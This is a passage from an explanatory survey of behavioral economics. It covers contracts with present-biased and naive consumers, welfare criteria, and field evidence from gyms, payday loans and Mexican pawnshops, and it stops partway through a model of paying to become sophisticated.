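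Under Gottlieb and Zhang's assumptions, the timing of consumption still becomes efficient as the horizon grows when the lender is a monopolist, but a naive consumer ends up worse off than if she had refused the contract.

The type of promise matters even more than contract length. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* also covers a task that takes effort over several periods. Effort cannot fall below zero, so the most attractive promise is that next period's work will finish the job. Each self then leaves some of the work for later, and present bias affects every period instead of only the last.

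Heidhues and Kőszegi's repayments have the same form, because the borrower expects one large payment to clear the debt. If we add a third repayment date to their example, the same reasoning gives a loan of 7 and payments of 1, 2 and 4. The naive borrower's long-run utility drops from 0.5 to −3.5, while a sophisticated borrower's rises from 1 to 1.5. A longer contract helps naive people if the firm can promise them very high consumption at the end, but hurts them if the best it can promise is an early end to their payments.

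### Why hidden bias does more harm than hidden naivety

In Gottlieb and Zhang's market, firms need to know a consumer's β but not her β̂, because β̂ affects how she values a contract but not which option she takes or what she costs the firm. Every naive consumer with the same β therefore gets the same contract. In the three-period example, the naive consumer thinks this contract is worth 1.5. A sophisticated consumer knows that she would take the real option, so she values the contract at only 2/3 + 0.5 × (2/3 + 1/3) = 1.17. Both value the sophisticated consumer's rigid contract at 1.22, so neither wants the other's contract.

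A monopolist wants to charge higher prices to people who are more naive, so if it cannot observe naivety, it may have to pay rents or distort contracts. Competing firms break even on everyone, so they gain nothing from finding out who is more naive.

A hidden β does affect the firm's costs. Suppose a time-consistent consumer takes the contract designed for β = 0.5. She really does choose the imaginary option, and so consumes 4/9 + 25/9 = 3.22 out of an income of 1. The firm loses 2.22. To keep her away, firms have to make this contract less attractive to her, which also makes it worse for the present-biased consumer. Gottlieb and Zhang show that in long contracts the more biased consumer then spends too much at the start and saves too little, and that her loss does not vanish as the horizon grows. Only the most consistent type gets the contract it would get if firms could see β. (This holds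 in the one equilibrium that survives a standard restriction on what firms may infer from unexpected offers.)

The imaginary option also fails if consumers can deal with several firms at once. A consumer could take the promise of 25/9 and borrow against it elsewhere. Firms therefore cannot promise more than they can afford to pay, and consumers can undo any commitment they buy by taking another loan. Gottlieb and Zhang find that consumers consume what they would if they could only save and borrow on their own, and that the loss again persists however long the contract is. This limitation is serious because people often hold several credit cards. Heidhues and Kőszegi's result also needs exclusive contracts, or at least a fee for refinancing elsewhere.

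Galperti argued that competition would not give inconsistent buyers an efficient device even if everyone forecast correctly. The earlier savings example with t = 0.2 shows why. Saving costs 1 and is worth 2 or 0.5, so it is worthwhile only half the time. An efficient device that breaks even pays the inconsistent buyer 0.3 when she saves and charges her 0.3 when she does not, which gives her the full surplus of 0.50. But a consistent buyer would also take this device, because she values it at 0.55 and an ordinary account at cost at only 0.50. She would save every time, and the provider would lose 0.3 on her.

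A consistent buyer who could save on her own does not want the device at the monopolist's prices, but competition makes it cheap enough to attract her.

Providers therefore have to reduce the device's flexibility until the lost surplus at least equals the consistent buyer's advantage from using it. In the example with t = 0.9, where efficient saving runs from 100 to 225, Galperti's formulas imply a range of about 131 to 177 if each device breaks even on its own. A monopolist facing equal numbers of the two buyers allows a wider range, from 121 to 186. Under competition, the inconsistent buyer keeps the surplus but gets less flexibility than under monopoly.

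### When the strength of temptation varies

Gottlieb and Zhang's efficiency result relies on firms knowing exactly how tempted a consumer will be. *Naïve stochastic present bias and credit* (Citanna and Siconolfi, 2022) lets β change from period to period, for instance with stress from a divorce or job loss. Firms know the probabilities but not each period's β, and the consumer is too optimistic about β.

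A sophisticated consumer would choose the same consumption whatever her β turned out to be. An optimist bets on being patient by accepting less consumption in the states she thinks unlikely. The firm cannot see β, so it has to offer each later self a choice of options. Her consumption then varies with her temptation throughout the contract, not just at the end. Citanna and Siconolfi prove that, with bounded utility and some conditions on discounting, the welfare loss does not vanish however long the contract is. This holds at any income if every β she considers possible can actually occur.

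Citanna and Siconolfi also dispute that naive people always borrow too much. In their simple case, with utility function v and no discounting or initial present bias, the best contract sets initial consumption c₀ so that 1/v′(c₀) equals the average of 1/v′(c) in each later period. Suppose a naive consumer's later consumption is equally likely to be 1 or 4, which averages 2.5. A sophisticated consumer would consume 2.5 in every period. With v = √c, the naive consumer's initial consumption is 2.25, so she borrows less than the sophisticated one. With v = −1/c it is 2.92, so she borrows more. With logarithmic utility, the boundary between these cases, both borrow the same amount. Citanna and Siconolfi attribute Heidhues and Kőszegi's finding of overborrowing to the assumption that consumers can borrow only once.

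### Similar contracts without conflicting selves

Chatterjee and Garrett keep the random impatience but remove the conflict between selves. In the version of their model closest to Gottlieb and Zhang's, the borrower's discount factor is always low, but she believes it may be high.

Suppose a consumer's discount factor is always 0.5, but she is almost certain that it will be 1 from period 2 on. With utility √c, no interest and an income of 1, the best contract approaches the one for the naive consumer above. It offers a choice between nothing now with a very large amount later, and a smoother plan on much worse terms. She expects to choose the first option but chooses the second, and consumes 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 in the three periods. Apart from the last period, the contract suits someone whose discount factor is the average that she expects.

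The long-run criterion weights all three periods equally. By that standard she should consume 1/3 in each period, so her actual consumption comes too early. Because she has only one self, Chatterjee and Garrett apply her true discount factor, which gives the periods weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Standard | Best consumption (% of income) | Actual consumption (% of income) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
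| Long-run criterion | 33, 33, 33 | 44, 44, 11 | Too early |
| True discount factor in each period | 76, 19, 5 | 44, 44, 11 | Too late |

By their standard, long contracts do not remove the loss. The timing of consumption comes to suit the patience the borrower expects to have, but she is actually less patient.

### Penalties when everyone forecasts correctly

Chatterjee and Garrett's general model also covers borrowers whose beliefs are correct, and they still get worse terms on early consumption. In one example with three periods, the borrower has √c utility and an income with a present value of 3, and the firm's interest rate is 50 percent. She does not discount period 2 when she signs, but in period 2 her discount factor for period 3 is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. Solving their conditions gives the following.

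| | If impatient | If patient |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient consumption in periods 2 and 3 | 1.73 and 0.97 | 1.73 and 3.89 |
| Consumption under the competitive contract | 2.25 and 1.27 | 1.30 and 3.41 |
| Cost of that consumption to the firm, at period-2 value | 3.10 | 3.57 |

When the borrower signs, she wants more consumption in period 3 if she turns out to be patient, because she will then value it more. But the firm cannot observe whether she is patient. If it offered the efficient plans, she would always claim to be patient, because she would get the same amount in period 2 and more in period 3. The firm therefore gives less consumption in period 2 under the patient option, which makes that option less attractive to her if she is impatient. If she is impatient and takes the other option, she gets 13 percent less in present value, which looks like a penalty for repaying late.

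The patient self also consumes too late. She would rather have 1.43 and 3.22, which costs the firm the same. But an impatient self would then choose that option too, and the firm would make a loss. Competition already gives the borrower the highest expected utility possible when firms must break even and cannot see her patience, so a regulator facing the same two constraints cannot make her better off.

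Heidhues and Kőszegi argued that a model with rational, time-consistent borrowers would predict roughly the opposite contract, one that is expensive to repay early but cheap to reschedule. Their argument assumes that borrowers are unsure how painful early repayment will be. In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, borrowers are instead unsure how much they will care about the future, and this difference is enough to reverse the prediction. A penalty for late repayment is therefore not by itself evidence that borrowers are naive.

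The size of the penalty is more informative about whether borrowers are naive. When beliefs are correct and there are many possible discount factors, Chatterjee and Garrett find that slightly less patience leads to only slightly worse terms. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, a naive borrower pays a large penalty even if her forecast is almost right. Large penalties for small delays are therefore better explained by naivety, although they can also arise with correct beliefs if there are only a few possible discount factors.

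Borrowers' expectations would be better evidence. In the example with correct beliefs, borrowers expect to take the expensive option half the time, and they do. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, naive borrowers are sure they will avoid it but always take it. Forecasts from payday borrowers, for instance, can help tell these cases apart.

Even perfect data on borrowers' forecasts would not show whether a borrower who is wrong about her patience consumes too early or too late. In the limiting case where Chatterjee and Garrett's borrower is certain that she will be patient, she signs the same contract as Gottlieb and Zhang's fully naive consumer and makes the same choices from it. The two papers reach different verdicts on her timing only because one counts her impatience in each period as a lapse and the other counts it as what she really wants.

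## Evidence on who forecasts wrongly and what contract choices reveal

A researcher can test whether people forecast wrongly by comparing what they say they will do with what they later do. The researcher can also test whether people expect a conflict between their present and future selves by measuring how much they will pay to have their later choices restricted. The table applies both measurements to the gym customers from earlier sections.

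| Customer | Visits she forecasts | Visits she makes | Extra she would pay for compulsory attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, sophisticated | none | none | 2 |
| β = 0.5, β̂ = 0.7 | none | none | 2 |
| β = 0.5, fully naive | all | none | 0 |
| Good and bad days, too optimistic | 75% | 25% | 0 |

The first two customers predict their behaviour correctly and expect a conflict. The last two forecast wrongly and refuse to pay, so a researcher cannot distinguish them with these measurements, even though only the naive customer has conflicting preferences. To distinguish them, the researcher would have to describe the day in question to each of them beforehand and ask what she should do. The naive customer would want to go, while the optimistic one would want to stay at home.

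### Why the timing of an action is not enough

A time-consistent person may wait until just before the deadline to finish a task, in the hope of an easier day. Researchers have often classed people as present-biased because they finish this late.

Suppose someone must finish a task by tomorrow, and the effort it takes each day is one of two equally likely amounts, which she learns only on that day. For a time-consistent person, the amounts are 1 and 3. Tomorrow's effort averages 2, so she does the task today if it takes 1 and waits if it takes 3. For a present-biased person with β = 0.5, the amounts are 1 and 5. Tomorrow's effort averages 3, which she counts as 1.5, so she also does the task today at the low amount and waits at the high one. Both finish today half the time and tomorrow otherwise, so an observer who cannot see the effort cannot tell them apart.

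Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove this in general. They assume that the observer knows the exact probability of finishing in each period and that the payoff from finishing is drawn from the same distribution every time. For any β and β̂, the probability that a person who has not yet finished will do so never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, any such pattern fits any β and δ under some distribution of payoffs, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. Completion times alone therefore cannot rule out that the person is time-consistent.

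An analyst can estimate β by assuming a particular payoff distribution, but the estimate may be wrong. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a consistent person, whose true β is 1, has five periods to finish a task, and her payoff is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. An analyst who knows the mean, the variance and δ estimates β at about 0.82 if he wrongly assumes a normal distribution and 0.57 if he wrongly assumes an extreme-value distribution. The normal model fits so well that the mistake would be hard to detect in a real data set.

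The analyst can learn more about β by knowing what the person would pay at each point to have someone else do the task. In this example, five periods of such data still leave β almost unrestricted, but twenty restrict it to a narrow range if the analyst knows δ.

Self-imposed deadlines are also hard to interpret. Some students choose early coursework deadlines, and researchers have taken this as a sign of sophistication. But under Heidhues and Strack's assumptions, nobody with this kind of present bias wants an earlier deadline. A sophisticated agent could want one if the task became harder with time. Suppose it takes 0.9 units of effort today, 1 tomorrow and 1.5 the day after, and β = 0.5, so future effort counts half as much as present effort. If the deadline is tomorrow, she does the task then, which counts as 0.5 from today's point of view. If she has an extra day, she puts the task off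 again tomorrow, and the effort counts as 0.75 from today's point of view.

### Measuring naivety from choices

Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, defines naivety without assuming the β-δ formula or any other for preferences over time. A person chooses between deciding later and accepting a lottery that gives her the option she now prefers with probability κ and the other option otherwise. If she is indifferent at κ*, she acts as though she expects to choose the option she now prefers with probability κ*. She is sophisticated if κ* equals how often she later chooses it, and naive if κ* is higher.

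For example, the gym customer with θ = 0.4 values open access at 0.8. Compulsory attendance is worth 2 to her, so a 40 percent chance of it is worth the same as open access, and κ* = 0.4. If her tastes always change, she never goes, and the gap of 0.4 between κ* and her actual probability of attending measures her naivety.

Two other motives can distort κ*. The first is the wish to avoid the self-control cost in temptation preferences. The earlier customer who resists staying at home values open access at 1 and compulsory attendance at 2, so κ* = 0.5 and she looks pessimistic, even though she correctly forecasts that she will always go. Le Yaouanq shows that these costs can explain almost any apparent pessimism but never apparent naivety.

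A taste for flexibility has the opposite effect. Suppose a customer correctly expects 75 percent of days to be good. She values open access at 1.5 and compulsory attendance at only 1, so she rejects every lottery, including the one that would make her attend for certain. She then attends on only 75 percent of days, so she looks naive even though her forecast is correct. The method is most reliable when people have no good reason to choose the worse option.

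Le Yaouanq's experiment meets this condition. In September 2015, 171 workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk could earn $0.40 on each of ten days by logging in to a website, with no reminders. Beforehand, they made choices between this rule and receiving the payment with probability κ whether or not they logged in. One of these choices was applied, on one randomly chosen day. On average, workers expected to remember to log in on 82 to 86 percent of days but did so on only 58 percent.

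By this measure, 56 percent of participants were naive, 29 percent sophisticated and 15 percent pessimistic. All but one of the sophisticated participants logged in either every day or never. Naive participants overestimated their log-ins by 51 percentage points on average, and most expected to forget sometimes, as a partially naive person would.

Ten days is a short record, and a person who forgets once may also forget on every later day. Someone who correctly believes she is equally likely to remember every day or never would therefore look naive half the time. Le Yaouanq allows for this and still rejects, at the 1 percent level, the hypothesis that fewer than 47 percent of participants were naive. This is strong evidence that participants wrongly forecast their own memory, but it is not evidence of present bias, because nobody would later prefer nothing to $0.40.

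### Gym members who pay more per visit

Contract choices outside the laboratory can be explained in more ways. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, matched the contracts of 7,752 members of three New England clubs with their daily attendance over about three years. Of these members, 866 began on a monthly contract without an employer's subsidy. In their first six months they paid an average of $75 a month and came 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. A ten-visit pass was available for $100, and 80 percent of them would have saved money by buying passes instead. Those who joined early enough for their whole membership to be observed lost an average of $614 by not doing so.

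A naive member might choose the monthly contract because she expects to come often, while a sophisticated member might choose it because visits cost nothing at the door, which makes her later self more likely to go. The sophisticated member would then be paying about $32 a month more for the same number of visits in exchange for commitment.

Members' behavior after they stopped going counts against this second explanation. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and her cancellation, at a cost of $187, and a gym she no longer used gave her no commitment. Members on the monthly contract were also 17 percent more likely than those on the annual contract to be enrolled after 14 months, although they had paid extra for the right to leave at any time. The monthly contract renewed automatically and the annual one did not, so this pattern would arise if people expected to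 cancel and kept putting it off, or if they forgot to cancel.

DellaVigna and Malmendier's evidence on forecasts is weaker because the forecasts and attendance records come from different people. The 48 gym users they surveyed in a Californian shopping mall expected an average of 9.5 visits in the coming month, compared with the average of 4.2 in the New England records. Quartz, in *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, describes a later experiment that compared forecasts with attendance for the same people. Its 836 new members expected to go three times a week, but went twice in the first week and were going once a week after two months.

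These findings are stronger evidence of wrong forecasts than of conflicting preferences. DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that members who overestimate how efficient they will be at getting to the gym, or at cancelling, would behave just like naive present-biased members. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the contract choices, though not the high forecasts.

### Payday borrowers who expect to borrow again

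A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, typically with a fee of $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured forecasts and demand for commitment among 1,205 customers of a large payday lender in early 2019. Each customer estimated her chance of taking another payday loan within eight weeks, then chose between various guaranteed sums and $100 that she would receive only if she stayed out of payday debt for those eight weeks.

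An example from Allcott and colleagues shows how the second question reveals a perceived conflict. A borrower thinks she has a 40 percent chance of avoiding new loans without the $100 reward and a 60 percent chance with it, so she expects to collect $60 on average. In the 20 percent of cases where the reward leads her to avoid a loan, doing so causes hardship equivalent to losing between $0 and $100, or about $50 on average, which lowers the reward's value by $10. If she expects her preferences to be consistent and doesn't mind risk, the reward is worth $50 to her. She will pay more only if she thinks her later self will borrow too readily and she wants to change that behavior.

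Borrowers valued the reward 30 percent more than they would have if their preferences were time-consistent and they were indifferent to risk. Most of them disliked risk, which should have lowered their valuations, so the true premium is probably larger. Their forecasts were nearly right, since they expected a 70 percent chance of borrowing again and 74 percent of those offered no reward did. From the premium, Allcott and colleagues estimate an average β̂ of 0.75. The small gap between forecast and behaviour then implies a β of about 0.72.

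These averages fit sophisticated present bias, but forecasts differed with borrowers' experience. The least experienced quarter, who had taken at most three loans from the lender in the previous six months, underestimated their borrowing by 20 percentage points. The other three-quarters were right on average. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as learning, and cite Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) as further evidence that people learn about their self-control when stakes are high and feedback is frequent. But the payday experiment compared different people at one time, so the difference could also reflect who keeps borrowing. If borrowers who discover their mistake stop borrowing, the experienced group will consist mainly of people who correctly expect to borrow again.

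Borrowers may also be mistaken about something other than self-control. A new borrower who is too optimistic about next month's income, or who has not thought about next month's bills, would make the same forecast. Allcott and colleagues' calculations hardly change under these alternatives, but attributing the gap to naivety about present bias is an assumption.

Allcott and colleagues then used the estimates to simulate regulation, measuring welfare by the long-run criterion. Because β̂ is so close to β, borrowers get 98 percent of the surplus that consistent borrowers would. A ban lowers welfare in the simulations because borrowers lose access to credit that they mostly use with correct forecasts of their own behavior. A limit on repeat borrowing, which forces borrowers to repay by the third period after taking the loan, raises welfare slightly in some simulations and lowers it in others.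 In the version published in 2022, Allcott and colleagues conclude that such limits might help by speeding up repayment.

The simulations take the need for a loan as given, so they leave out the possibility that people would save more if they could not borrow. They also assume no biases other than present bias and wrong forecasts. Before seeing the results, 103 academics and practitioners predicted on average that borrowers would underestimate their repeat borrowing by 30 percentage points, but the actual underestimate was 4.

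### People who pay to avoid what they would resist

A person who will pay for commitment expects a problem, but she doesn't necessarily expect to give in. Toussaert tested this with 120 participants in New York. They watched a changing number on a screen for 45 minutes and earned $2 each time they correctly reported it when prompted. They were tempted with a strange personal story written by someone else in the room, and anyone who read it gave up the pay for one of the five prompts.

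Participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a choice during the task. Forty-three of the 120 participants (36 percent) ranked no access first and the choice second, as people with costly self-control would. The share fell to 23 percent under a stricter classification that also used what participants would pay for a better-ranked menu. Only 2.5 percent ranked no access first and the other two equally, as sophisticated people who were sure to give in would.

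The most common ranking is also consistent with someone being unsure whether she will give in, like Eliaz and Spiegler's customer with θ between 0 and 1. Toussaert therefore asked participants for predictions, and almost everyone in this group expected to resist. The computer gave many participants the choice regardless of their ranking, and only one person in the group then read the story, compared with over 20 percent of the others.

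This is good evidence for temptation preferences, although the stakes were low. Of the 43, 18 would not give up a cent or work an extra minute, the smallest amounts on offer, to have no access rather than a choice. Curiosity about a story may also differ from the need for cash. Still, some payday borrowers may have valued the $100 reward partly because it would make staying out of debt less of a struggle.

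### Pawnshop borrowers who decline a helpful schedule

DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, studied borrowers who were much too optimistic. Their 2012 experiment covered about 4,500 clients of a pawnbroker in Mexico City. A client left gold as security, borrowed 70 percent of its value at 7 percent interest a month, and had 105 days to repay at any pace. If she failed, she lost the gold and anything she had already paid.

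On randomly chosen days, each branch offered only this contract, only a version with three monthly instalments, or a choice between the two. Clients who paid an instalment late owed a fee of 2 percent of the payment due, which the lender could collect only if they eventually recovered their gold. Requiring instalments reduced defaults by 7.7 percentage points and clients' financial costs by 19 percent, but only 11 percent of clients given a choice chose the instalment contract.

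DiTraglia and colleagues could estimate the schedule's effect on clients who would have declined it, because some clients had to use it and others had a choice. The schedule saved those who would have declined it an average of 192 pesos, about 7 percent of the loan. Too few clients chose the schedule to show whether it helped choosers more or less than decliners.

Clients' forecasts may explain why so few wanted the schedule. On average, they gave themselves a 92 percent chance of recovering their gold, but only 54 percent of those on the standard contract recovered theirs. Of all clients, 72 percent were certain they would recover it. Among those who would have declined the schedule, it saved clients who were certain 216 pesos and the rest 46, although this difference could be due to chance.

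Measured present bias explained less. It did not predict who took the schedule, and the schedule saved present-biased decliners less than it saved others, though again the difference could be due to chance. But the measure was crude, because it came from hypothetical choices between money tomorrow and money in a month, and between money in three months and money in four. In theory, take-up should depend on β̂, which the survey did not measure.

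These results fit wrong forecasts better than a foreseen conflict between selves, but a client without present bias would make the same mistake if they expected a windfall that never came. Some people may also have stayed away because the schedule was unfamiliar. Inattention is another possible explanation, because a fee may help people notice and remember payment dates. But reminders alone are not enough, since clients who promised to follow the same schedule, without fees, did no better. Ordinary impatience is an unlikely explanation, because only a discount rate above 1,000 percent a year would outweigh the savings.

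The pawnshop evidence also limits what one can conclude about learning. Of the clients surveyed, 87 percent had pawned before, yet as a group they were still far too confident that they would repay their current loan. The payday borrowers, by contrast, were forecasting whether they would take another loan.

### Do firms' menus sort people?

These studies show that people differ in their forecasts and in their demand for commitment, but not whether firms' menus sort them by these traits. To test that, a researcher has to measure the traits separately from their choice of contract.

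In the gym records, members on annual contracts came 10 percent more often in their second to fourth months than members on monthly contracts. This is some evidence of sorting by expected use, which ordinary price discrimination also predicts. Among monthly members, those who paid more per visit also took longer to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute this to differences in naivety, but because these members all had the same type of contract, it does not show that naive and sophisticated people choose different ones. The clubs did not record the attendance of people who paid per visit, so nobody can check whether those customers forecast better.

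The researchers designed the menu of contracts in the pawnshop study. The lender had previously offered only the flexible contract, and DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that the schedule would cut its profit per borrower by 12 to 19 percent. Even with this menu, clients who were certain of recovering their gold were no less likely than others to choose the schedule. This is a bigger problem for screening models than the result on present bias, because certainty is a belief, and in these models beliefs should determine which contract people choose.

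The gym experiment in *Who Chooses Commitment?* also found little sorting by perceived time inconsistency, and its results suggest one reason. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. Few people can want both, so many of these choices probably reflect confusion or a wish to please the experimenter. DiTraglia and colleagues report that average take-up across 14 studies of penalty contracts was 22 percent. When take-up is that low, a modest number of mistaken choices can hide any sorting by self-control.

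## Whose preferences and beliefs should count, and which policies help

Judging whether a contract harms the customer who signs it requires choosing which self's preferences to count and, if she and the firm disagree about her future tastes, whose probabilities to use. Even perfect measurements of people's forecasts and present bias would not settle the question without these choices.

### Four verdicts on one loan

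In Eliaz and Spiegler's credit card example, a naive borrower takes the full loan for 0.90, which leaves her 0.15 worse off by the preferences of the self who signs and 0.10 better off by those of her later self. A sophisticated borrower gets 0 by either self's preferences. The naive borrower therefore does better than the sophisticated one by the later self's preferences.

The verdict also depends on the forecast. A borrower with θ = 0.8 thinks she has an 80% chance of keeping her old tastes, in which case she will borrow ½ for 0.40 and gain 0.10, and a 20% chance of her tastes changing, in which case she will lose 0.15. Her signing self therefore values the contract at 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.05.

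| Value of the contract to the borrower with θ = 0.8 | Company's forecast | Her own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By her signing self's tastes | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| By the tastes she has when she borrows | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Of the four combinations, only the one Eliaz and Spiegler use shows a loss. They take the first self's point of view, as is usual, and assume that the firm's forecast is the unbiased one. They admit that the second assumption is arbitrary as far as the menu is concerned, because the firm would offer the same contracts if the customer's forecast were the unbiased one.

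The selves sometimes agree. For example, a gym customer who pays a flat fee of 2 and never goes is 2 worse off according to both selves' preferences.

### For and against the long-run criterion

The main argument for the long-run criterion is that the self who signs the contract is impartial between later periods. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, point out that when someone accepts a credit offer, both the spending and the repayment typically lie in the future, so her present bias discounts them by the same factor. Her later self gives extra weight to whichever period it is in, which none of her earlier selves would agree with.

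Another argument is that the later self's choice is a mistake. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes a version for addiction, in which a cue can temporarily weaken the influence of long-run considerations. An evaluator may then judge welfare by long-run utility and count episodes in which short-run utility dominates as mistakes. People who pay for commitment, as many payday borrowers were willing to do, seem to view their own short-run choices this way.

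Critics call the long-run criterion arbitrary because it gives no weight to the self who goes to the gym or spends the money. It also depends on timing, since a person who starts consuming on the day she signs is already present-biased then. And tastes can change for reasons other than present bias. In Eliaz and Spiegler's insurance example, the customer considers the risks too unlikely to think about until she has a policy, and then takes them seriously. Under the long-run criterion, her cover is worthless, although her later self may be the one who has thought about the risks properly.

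One alternative is the Pareto criterion, which treats the selves as separate people. It ranks one outcome above another only if some self prefers it and no self objects. By this standard the flat gym fee is harmful, but the full loan is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, because the selves disagree. The criterion also does not support useful commitments such as free compulsory attendance, which is worth 2 to the gym customer's signing self and −2 to her later self.

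*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) shows that the long-run and Pareto criteria can conflict even when β = 1. The β-δ formula describes how each self ranks possible futures, but not how she ranks whole histories that include her past. Suppose a person who does not discount can have 2 units of pleasure today and 1 tomorrow, or 1 today and 2 tomorrow. Today she is indifferent. If tomorrow's self gives past pleasures half weight, that self prefers the second history, by 2.5 to 2. The second history is better by the Pareto criterion, but the long-run criterion ranks the two equally. The objection depends on an assumption about how people value their own past, which their remaining choices cannot reveal.

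Bernheim presents an approach, developed with Rangel, that defines welfare in terms of people's choices, without assuming anything about their underlying objectives. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. A correctly informed borrower would choose the smaller loan in advance but the larger one on the day, so this approach also does not rank the two loans.

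Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, instead let the planner be unsure which choices reveal what a person really wants. A planner who dislikes this uncertainty values policies that do reasonably well either way. In the credit example, the most cautious planner would give the borrower the smaller loan, which leaves her at 0 by both standards. A planner who averaged the two standards would also choose the smaller loan if the signing self's weight were above 40 percent. If the planner also counted the company's profit, that weight would have to be above 80 percent, because the second half of the loan costs 0.30 and is worth 0.50 to the later self.

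The long-run criterion is most convincing when the later self acts on a passing impulse and the person herself asks for restraint, and least convincing when her tastes change because she has learned something.

### One self, two forecasts

If a person's preferences are consistent, nobody has to choose which of her selves' preferences should count, but she can still be wrong about which tastes she will have. The optimistic gym customer who pays 1.5 for access expects to break even, but she loses 1 on average under the true probabilities.

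Chatterjee and Garrett use the firms' probabilities in such cases. They cite Grubb's argument that a firm learns customers' preferences by dealing with many similar customers, an advantage each customer lacks. Correcting a forecast is also easier to defend than overriding a preference, because the customer would want to use the right probabilities if she knew them. However, the firm learns from experience about the average customer, and an unusually confident customer may know something about herself that the firm does not.

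When borrowers' preferences do not conflict and their beliefs are correct, there is no need to choose which preferences or beliefs should count. In Chatterjee and Garrett's market, there is then no case for intervention either, because a regulator who cannot observe borrowers' patience cannot improve on competition.

### Firms that find out who is naive

In the models so far, firms mostly have to infer people's beliefs from the contracts those people choose. But firms also collect data about their customers, and Heidhues and Kőszegi study what happens when a firm uses such data to judge who is likely to be naive and makes different people different offers. They cite evidence that credit card companies send less educated people offers with low introductory rates and high late fees.

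The first example is a bank account that costs nothing to provide and is worth $3 without overdrafts. If the bank charges p per dollar of overdraft, some customers overdraw by 2 − p dollars and others by 4 − p.

Suppose first that the heavier users simply value overdrafts more than other customers do. With free overdrafts, the account is worth $11 to them and $5 to the others. If heavier users are in the majority, a monopolist bank that cannot tell customers apart charges $11 and serves only them. Once it can tell them apart, it also sells the account to the others for $5. The bank earns more and no customer is worse off, so this is a Pareto improvement.

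Now suppose that everyone expects to overdraw by 2 − p dollars, but naive customers overdraw by another 2 dollars by mistake, for instance because they mistime their bills. These extra overdrafts are worth nothing to them. They will not pay in advance for overdrafts they don't expect, so the bank can profit from the mistake only through the fee. A fee of p earns the bank an unexpected 2p from each naive customer. The fee also discourages useful overdrafts, which lowers the value of every account by p²/2. If a share α of customers are naive, the bank maximises 2αp − p²/2 and sets p = 2α.

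With equal numbers of naive and sophisticated customers, everyone faces an overdraft fee of 1. If the bank can tell them apart, sophisticated customers pay no fee and naive ones pay 2.

| Dollars per customer | Bank cannot tell them apart | Bank can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly: sophisticated customer | 0 | 0 |
| Monopoly: naive customer | −2 | −4 |
| Monopoly: bank's average profit | 5.50 | 6 |
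| Competition: sophisticated customer | 5.50 | 5 |
| Competition: naive customer | 3.50 | 3 |
| Average total surplus in either market | 4.50 | 4 |

Under competition, the information makes both groups of customers worse off and earns the banks nothing. Sophisticated customers lose because profits from naive customers no longer subsidize their accounts. This result does not depend on the long-run criterion, since no self values the accidental overdrafts.

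When a firm exploits naive customers, the effect on total welfare depends on whose trades it makes less efficient. Let e be the charge that naive customers do not expect, and k(e) the waste it causes, which grows ever faster as e rises.

| Who bears the waste | Example | Firm's choice of e | Effect of perfect information on total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | Lenders offer everyone too large a loan | k′(e) = α | Lowers it if k′/k″ rises with e |
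| Sophisticated customers | Phone users forgo useful calls to avoid overage charges | k′(e) = α | Maximises it |
| Naive customers | Car dealers sell worthless rust-proofing | k′(e) = 1 | None |

If the waste affects everyone, information raises e for the group with more naive people and lowers it for the other. This usually increases total waste, because waste grows faster at higher charges. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's credit market, information always lowers welfare if borrowers are "prudent", meaning that uncertainty about the future makes them save more, as studies find it does for most people.

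If only sophisticated customers waste effort avoiding a charge, a firm that can identify them has no reason to impose it on them, and charging naive customers creates no waste. But partial information can increase waste. Suppose k(e) = e²/8, as in the bank example, and a tenth of customers are naive. If the firm can divide customers into two equal groups, one with no naive customers and one in which a fifth are naive, average waste rises from 0.018 to 0.032.

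The car dealer gains from the extras, and pays for them, only when it sells to naive buyers. It therefore offers the same extras however many naive buyers it expects.

The discrimination is not a Pareto improvement in any of these cases. Under monopoly, it either changes nothing or raises the charge for naive people in the group that the firm believes to be more naive. Under competition, sophisticated people in the other group lose some of the subsidy they received from naive customers. Naive customers may gain when they stop paying that subsidy, but only if the unexpected charge does not rise too much.

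Heidhues and Kőszegi's main analysis assumes that everyone in a group has the same beliefs at signing, so firms cannot use a menu to separate them. In a version of their credit market where firms do not know borrowers' beliefs, they find that outside information has the same effects on welfare. They leave other such markets to future research. In Gao and Guo's model, where a monopolist screens by beliefs, better information raises surplus.

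Asking customers for consent does not solve the problem. In later work that they describe briefly, Heidhues and Kőszegi find that naive customers agree too easily to share their data, because they do not realise how firms will use it.

### When people can pay to become sophisticated

People can also learn about themselves. In Balzer and Young's model, everyone starts out fully naive. After seeing a monopolist's menu and before choosing a contract, each person can become fully sophisticated at a cost, for example by thinking harder or consulting an adviser. Costs differ between people, and F(x) is the share whose cost is at most x.

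1. A sophisticated customer takes the commitment contract, which is worth 0 to her and earns the firm S. Let x be the long-run loss of someone who stays naive. Becoming sophisticated saves her x, so she does it if it costs her no more than that. A share 1 − F(x) stay naive.
2. To impose a loss of x, the firm charges the naive customer u(a) + x for the real action a. Her later self accepts this price only if x ≤ Δ + v(a) − u(a), where Δ is again the largest value of u − v.
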